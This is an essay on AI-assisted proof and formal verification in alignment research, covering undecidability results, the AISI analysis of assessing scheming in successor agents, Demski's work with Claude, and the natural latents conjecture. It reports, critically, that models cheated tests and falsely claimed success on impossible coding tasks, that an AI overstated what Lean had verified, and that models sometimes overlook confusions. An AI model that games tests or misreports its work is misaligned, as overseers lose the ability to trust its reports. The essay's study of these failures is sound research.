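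A commenter on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gave the software-only example of proving that a program will never set off an unknown bug in someone else's database server. A programmer could specify that the program affects nothing outside itself, but then the program would be useless. If the program may affect other computers, the specification has to describe every way they might go wrong, including ways nobody has discovered.

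Lists of rules can be incomplete for another reason, even when every term has an exact definition. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that reads programs and decides whether they may run. One rule is that a program must never perform a certain action. A program might search for an even number above 2 that isn't the sum of two primes, and perform the forbidden action if it finds one. This program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, and the conjecture was still open in November 2026.

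Pérez-Acle proves that no set of rules with machine-checkable evidence can certify every safe program and no unsafe ones. Such rules would let us decide whether any given program ever stops, which Alan Turing proved impossible. A monitor can catch every violation as a program runs, but it can't approve every safe program in advance. A time limit makes the question decidable, though any checker that is always right must run for nearly the whole limit on some programs.

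*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) uses a related theorem to argue that alignment is undecidable for sufficiently general AI. "Undecidable" means that no single method gives the right answer for every program, so the result doesn't rule out a proof that a particular program is safe. As Omohundro told Dickson's readers, engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design software that is easy to verify. Pérez-Acle's simulations, which included 2.2 million random programs, also suggest that the obstacle comes from programs built to cause it rather than from typical ones. According to Pérez-Acle, a gatekeeper can still offer a checkable list that contains every program it must allow and none that it must refuse. The list may include or omit programs that the gatekeeper is free to allow or refuse.

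### Is the evidence good enough?

Before deploying a system, somebody has to decide what the proofs, experiments and arguments together show. In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI (2026) expect this to be a weak point if AI agents take over alignment research. They imagine each generation of agents helping to assess the next. The resulting overall safety assessment estimates the probability that the next agent isn't scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective).

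Some tasks, such as proving a theorem, are crisp, meaning they have clear criteria for success and experts reliably agree on the answer. Other tasks are fuzzy, meaning they lack clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise, since anyone can tell whether a picture contains a bus even if they can't define one. The dangerous tasks are those on which human judgement is systematically wrong.

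Bowkis and colleagues think alignment research is full of such tasks. Researchers can't safely deploy a powerful AI to see whether it does something catastrophic, so they study substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and have to judge how much the results reveal about the system they care about. Later experiments often expose a bad judgement in other sciences, but in alignment the first clear sign of a mistake could be a catastrophe.

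People make these mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect AI agents' mistakes to be harder to find. Training on human approval removes only the errors that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that people wouldn't think to look for. For example, an agent might put a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model taking it. Agents may produce more research than people can review carefully, and some of their arguments may be too strange for people to follow. These problems can arise without deliberate sabotage. Models from spring 2026 already showed related faults. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples.

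The assessment can also be wrong even when every individual result is sound. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of being a schemer, and ten papers all find no sign of scheming. Each paper had a 90% chance of this result if the agent isn't scheming and a 30% chance if it is. If the papers are independent, each one triples the odds that the agent isn't scheming, so after all ten the chance that it is scheming is about 1 in 59,000.

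Now suppose all ten papers rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. If it is wrong, a scheming agent will also pass each test 90% of the time. Given all ten papers, the chance that the agent is scheming is about 1 in 11. A hundred more papers based on the same theory would hardly change this. Papers by AI agents are especially likely to share errors, because copies of one model have the same weights and training.

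The calculation is exact, so a prover could check it or a much more complicated version. The prover can't supply the 10% or reveal a shared assumption that nobody has noticed. "Given these probabilities and dependencies, the risk is below 1%" is a formal statement, but whether the evidence justifies deployment also depends on whether people believe those figures and how much risk they will accept. Writing the argument out still helps, because critics can then dispute the 10% directly.

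Bowkis and colleagues discuss two ways to train agents for such judgements. One is to train them on easier tasks and hope that the skill carries over. For example, an agent might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests and then try to design better ones. But if the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the agent won't learn to measure it well from them either. Predicting what carries over also requires the missing theory of what training produces.

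The alternative is scalable oversight, which includes debate and other methods of breaking a hard question into parts that people can judge. Some of the parts will still be fuzzy. Existing methods also assume that the answers are easy to combine, but they aren't when each answer is a probability and the errors are correlated. The stability condition in the debate theorems limits how much errors in the parts can affect the conclusion, but someone has to show that a real safety assessment meets it.

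They propose several experiments to make progress on this:

- Give agents the records of a finished research project, and compare how well they and human researchers continue it.
- Test whether agents can forecast sets of related events.
- Have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies, scored by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions.
- Have one team hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with help from AI agents, tries to find them.

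All of these are measurable because they use tasks whose answers someone already knows or can work out. Researchers would still have to judge whether an agent that does well on such tasks can be trusted to assess a more capable successor.

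## Is the statement or the proof the harder part?

Abram Demski's *What comes with cheap math?* is the fullest first-hand account of an alignment theorist delegating proofs to AI. It describes two months of "vibe research" he did with Anson Berns in 2026. They worked mostly with Claude Opus 4.8, got some second opinions from GPT 5.5, and asked Claude to verify everything in Lean.

### Two months of vibe research

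They wanted to know when people can justifiably trust an AI. They modelled human science and philosophy as one logical inductor, and an AI that keeps getting better as another. A logical inductor assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them over time.

Demski took the definition of trust from a philosophy paper, "Deference Done Better", which proposes that deferring to an expert means preferring to make any decision with the expert's opinions instead of your own. The paper expresses this as a condition on estimates. Roughly, if you learn that the expert values something at t or more, you should then expect it to be worth at least t. If an AI values a plan at 10 or more, someone who learns this and still expects the plan to be worth only 6 doesn't trust the AI in this sense. Demski translated the paper's results to logical inductors, and then he and Berns asked whether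 particular proposals met the condition. Demski looked mostly for positive results and Berns for negative ones.

Demski did not read the Lean proofs or even the Lean statements. Instead, he asked the AI how the proofs had gone and whether they formalized what the English version claimed, and he studied the English proofs as he would any mathematics paper. Several times this exposed big gaps between what the AI had claimed and what Lean had verified, and he expects there are more.

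He can't confidently say that any of this was faster than working alone. Working with Claude drew his attention towards intuitions and away from the mathematics, so he doesn't know how soon he would have reached similar results by himself. He thinks Claude had passed a tipping point, because he could now "just keep going and keep making progress". But results came faster than he could judge them. He had already spent a couple of weeks slowly reviewing them, and thought a rough draft he had vetted himself would take at least two more.

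For each result, Demski has to compare the Lean code with the written explanation, the explanation with the idea he was trying to express, and the idea with reality. The kernel makes none of these comparisons. He also lists large gaps between the model and the world that would remain even if every result held up. For example, the model leaves out self-fulfilling prophecies, and it covers choosing a good objective but not whether training would give an AI that objective. He concludes, "Human discernment is still a bottleneck."

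His complaint in early 2025 was different. In *Anti-Slop Interventions?* he reported that when he described a technical problem to an AI, it gave him a plausible proof with a step that assumed what he wanted to prove. Claude 3.5 was the first model to fool him for a little while, and the holes in o1's proofs took him longer to find. The remedy he already had in mind was to ask for a machine-checkable version and count the proof as a failure if the model couldn't produce one.

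By 2026, AI models could often produce a formal proof, but the theorem's statement can still be wrong. Demski points out that it is easy to fudge a Lean theorem by adding assumptions. For example, a theorem that assumes an AI is trustworthy and concludes that it is trustworthy has a valid one-line proof.

### A conjecture that had to wait for its proof

Another alignment project had a nearly exact statement in April 2025 but no valid proof until August 2026. In it, John Wentworth and David Lorell study which concepts different minds are likely to share. Their main tool is the natural latent, a variable that captures what two sets of observations have in common.

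Suppose X and Y are two batches of 1,000 rolls of the same loaded die, and Λ describes how the die is loaded. Then Λ is a natural latent if:

- once you know Λ, X tells you almost nothing more about Y;
- once you know X, Y tells you almost nothing more about Λ, and the same is true with X and Y swapped.

The latent's three errors measure, in bits, how much information each "almost" allows for. The second condition is stricter for a *deterministic* natural latent, because X alone must nearly determine Λ, and so must Y. For example, suppose we attach the result of an unrelated coin toss to Λ. The new variable is as good a natural latent as Λ, since neither batch of rolls carries any information about the toss. But it isn't deterministic, because even all the rolls together leave one bit undetermined.

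Wentworth and Lorell conjectured that whenever the looser kind exists, so does the stricter kind. Specifically, *there is a constant C such that whenever some natural latent has errors adding up to ε, some deterministic one has errors adding up to at most Cε*. In April 2025 they offered $500 for a proof. They said a C of 2 or 3 would be enough, and anything much larger might be a judgement call. In May they announced another bounty, for a related problem.

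In August 2025, after working on little else for four months, they closed the first bounty with their own proof, *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The proof gave a C of 9. They expected to base nearly all their later work on this result, and within two weeks they published *Natural Latents*, a paper based on it.

In *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen explain that they set out to understand each step of the proof and improve the constant, but after about twenty hours they found a fatal flaw in it. One step replaced Λ with a new variable and relied on the errors growing by at most a small multiple. With Lorell's help, they showed that the errors could grow without limit.

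Harwood and Gillen still believed the conjecture, because the worst case their computer searches found needed a C of only about 1.82. They couldn't prove it, but in January 2026 they suggested that an automated prover might in the next year or two.

That was a good forecast. In August 2026, after about a month of experiments with AI models, Lorell posted a Lean proof of the conjecture with C = 1,771. Other people, also using AI, soon reduced the constant to below 7 and proved that it has to be more than 2, so the numerical searches had missed the worst cases.

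This proof was hard even for the AI systems of 2026. Another researcher had spent about two weeks prompting Claude Fable for the same result and one more week trying to formalize it in Lean, then gave up because the model kept finding flaws and fixing them.

Checking the statement was comparatively easy because it was short and somebody had already written it in Lean without AI help. With a little extra code, Lorell's proof also proved that version, and Comparator accepted it. But a later extension to more than two variables initially had the wrong statement. Its author had reviewed the definitions and was satisfied with them, then noticed that the theorem covered a weaker kind of natural latent than intended. The author has since proved both versions.

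The proof was the harder part of this problem once Wentworth and Lorell had their definitions. Their question was vague only about how large C could be. C = 1,771 satisfies a Lean statement that begins "there is a C", but they almost certainly had a smaller constant in mind when they offered the money.

### Why the statement may be harder

Most alignment questions are much less precise than this. Demski wrote in *Anti-Slop Interventions?* that, as far as he knew, the field had no good formal model of what it would mean to solve the hardest parts of AI safety. The mathematician behind the Manifund proposal admitted something similar, and ARC's anomaly detection problem still has no exact statement.

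In an exchange with Joe Carlsmith, Wentworth gave a reason to expect this to last. Suppose a theorist asks an AI whether a paper is missing a key concept. If the AI names one, the theorist can usually check that example. But if it answers that the paper looks good, the theorist has nothing to check, because that is a claim about every concept anyone might think of. Wentworth says models already sometimes politely overlook a basic confusion in what he shows them.

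Carlsmith replied that other fields have the same difficulty. An AI company that asks a model for a better network design also can't tell what the model failed to suggest, and commercial pressure will push companies to solve the problem. Wentworth accepted much of this. However, the company can at least train a network with the suggested design and measure whether it learns faster, and nobody has a comparable test for a definition of trust.

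Without such a test, a bad concept can last a long time. Bowkis and colleagues cite the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists thought light travelled through. Physicists gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. A prover could have worked out the consequences of the aether theory without discovering that the aether didn't exist.

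AI systems have an easier time when people have already defined what counts as failure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) gave them ten alignment problems that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, and compared them with 28 people who had each published on the relevant problem. The researchers caution that their results may not carry over to open-ended work, and that the measurements are only proxies for how a model behaves in use.

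*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that the main obstacle is a lack of institutional capacity, which is neither the statement nor the proof. Some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months because they think research will speed up as AI becomes more capable. The paper rejects that theory. Demski's experience fits the paper's argument to some extent, since the machine had produced a folder full of results that one person still had to find time to read.

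### Definitions that come out of proofs

All this treats stating and proving as separate jobs, with one finished before the other begins. Mathematicians often don't work that way. The philosopher Imre Lakatos made the point in *Proofs and Refutations* with a formula about polyhedra, solids with flat faces. If V, E and F are the numbers of vertices, edges and faces, then

V − E + F = 2.

A cube has 8 vertices, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A well-known proof works by removing one face, stretching the rest of the surface flat, and taking the resulting network apart piece by piece to check that the total comes out right.

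A solid cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it has 16 vertices, 24 edges and 12 faces, which gives 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. A square picture frame with four flat sides to each bar gives 16 − 32 + 16 = 0. Lakatos preferred to ask which step of the proof these counterexamples break, rather than declare that they aren't polyhedra and keep changing the definition until every counterexample is excluded. Neither surface can be stretched flat after a face is removed, so the theorem should be about solids whose surfaces can. That condition is a new and useful concept, and it is hard to see why anyone would have thought of it before trying to prove the formula.

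A proof may also need a concept that doesn't appear in the statement. For example, if you cut two opposite corners off an 8-by-8 grid, you can't cover the remaining 62 squares with 31 dominoes. The quickest way to see why is to colour the grid like a chessboard, although the problem doesn't involve colours. Each domino covers one black square and one white one, but the two missing corners had the same colour, so there are 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other.

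In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis describes his second-best theorem as "shockingly easy to prove". The hard part was sensing that something like it should be true and finding the definitions that made it easy to express. One of those definitions later helped him solve a classical problem, which made his reputation. Bessis also quotes Peter Scholze, a Fields medalist, who cares about definitions more than anything else in mathematics but thinks "it is impossible to find the right definitions by pure thought". In his view, mathematicians have to find the problems that require those definitions.

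If that is right, faster proofs should lead to better definitions. When Wentworth and Lorell learned of the flaw in their proof in 2025, they thought it more than 80% likely that a big part of their theory was fatally flawed, and they started looking for a different way to measure a latent's errors. Harwood and Gillen doubted that they needed one. Lorell's later proof used the original kind of measure, so the fault had been in the earlier proof, not the definition. A prover that could have settled the conjecture that autumn would have saved them the search.

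They also went through a smaller version of the loop quickly. While trying to repair the proof, they posted a conjecture about what happens when several of these replacement steps are done in a row. Lorell soon refuted the most general version with a numerical example. After discussing the problem with an AI model for an evening, they had a proof of a narrower version that covered part of what they needed.

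A prover is useful to a theorist who has many candidate definitions and no strong preference among them. It can show that no agent satisfies a definition, or that two definitions are equivalent, but not that any of them captures what we mean by trust or harm. Someone also has to read more theorems for each definition added.

### Can AI supply the definitions too?

Computers were already generating conjectures in the 1980s, when Siemion Fajtlowicz's program Graffiti produced inequalities about networks of points and lines, some of which mathematicians later proved. Nearly any program can produce large numbers of true statements, so much of the skill lies in discarding the dull ones.

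Today's models can propose and reject conjectures during a research project. One participant in the natural latents work disliked that the theorem adds up all three errors. They wanted a deterministic latent whose error on the first condition was no larger than the original's, and whose other two errors were larger by at most a constant factor.

Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample. Let X be a fair coin toss and Y a slightly unreliable copy of it. Let Λ reveal X one time in a hundred, at random, and otherwise reveal nothing. On average this removes 1% of the connection between X and Y, and the other two errors are tiny. A deterministic latent can't reveal X only some of the time. If it removes any of the connection, its other two errors come to at least a hundred times as much. If Λ reveals X one time in a million, the factor is a million, so no constant is large enough.

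The participant agreed that the conjecture was false. Claude had also suggested a replacement that this example does not disprove. In the replacement, the three errors still add up, but the first can have any fixed weight. This is a sensible conjecture, and an AI model thought of it, but it is a small variation on a question that people had already asked and whose terms they had defined.

Inventing the terms is a bigger step. Collas wrote in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (August 2026) that no system yet chooses which definitions are worth making, though he knows of nothing that would prevent one from doing so. He cites a comparison in which language models' research ideas covered a narrower range than those in human papers and relied heavily on connecting existing work.

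Collas adds that somebody would still have to recognize a good definition when a machine produced one. Developers could train a model to rank definitions, but they would have to use an existing standard, and a definition's value becomes clear through what people later build on it. Donald Hobson's idea of scoring structures by how many other statements they help to settle partly answers this, since a fast prover can do some of that building straight away. This score would favour mathematically fruitful definitions, but an alignment theorist also needs definitions that capture the right concept.

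Some people who follow AI closely make the stronger claim that AI mathematics so far contains no new concepts. One argument is that great work forces even experts to learn a new way of thinking, whereas mathematicians with the right background can see almost immediately what an AI did and how.

This fits some of the year's results. Anyone who knows the Jacobian conjecture can check Alpöge's counterexample, and several mathematicians soon found their own proofs of the faster way to multiply matrices. It doesn't fit the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude, which experts were still working through after Lean had accepted it. That proof may be hard to follow because it contains new ideas or only because it is long, and nobody can say which until people have understood it. So the best argument for the claim that AI has produced no new concepts no longer holds, although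 the claim could still be true.

These cases better support the narrower claim that people had already stated each question in exact terms. The closest to an exception is the high-dimensional cubes in AlphaEvolve's card shufflings.

### Proofs without understanding

William Thurston, another Fields medallist, wrote that "The product of mathematics is clarity and understanding. Not theorems, by themselves." For most of history, theorems and understanding were hard to separate. According to Bessis, a mathematician who solved a famous conjecture had almost certainly found a new idea on the way, so the profession could reward theorems and get concepts as well. He thinks this no longer works because of AI.

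He quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt on the first round of First Proof, in February 2026. Litt said that human authors often introduced useful new objects and terms in their solutions, while the models "usually just plow ahead". Demski similarly observes that, in alignment, an impressive mathematical model used to be some evidence that its author had thought hard about the problem, but is now much weaker evidence.

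Thurston had also seen that proving too many theorems can drive people away from a field. Collas retells Thurston's account of foliations, his first subject, where he proved so much so quickly that people advised each other not to go into it. The field emptied within a couple of years, though Thurston didn't think its questions had run out. Agent foundations has far fewer researchers, so a similar loss could harm it more.

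Philosophers disagree about how much formal correctness matters. In *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, Weatherall and Wolfson argue that correctness, in the sense that someone could formalize the proof, is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable. The two natural latents proofs are a good test of this claim. The 2025 proof was wrong, but it was readable enough that two newcomers to the subject could find the mistake in twenty hours. The 2026 proof is right, but Lorell declined to write it out in prose because it was "not suitable for even impolite human company".

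What a theorist needs from a proof depends on what the theorem is for. If the theorem guarantees that a system is safe, and its statement and assumptions are sound, an unreadable proof is enough. Wentworth and Lorell wanted their theorem partly as a tool. They hoped to look for natural latents in real data, and an existence proof may not provide a practical way to compute one. Lorell's next aims were a smaller constant, a simpler proof and, if possible, one that constructs the latent. The people who reduced the constant C from 1,771 to below 7 partly wanted the same thing. One of them expected that, if the true value is about 2, a proof that gets close to it will have to use the real structure of the problem, while a proof that gets 500 probably won't.
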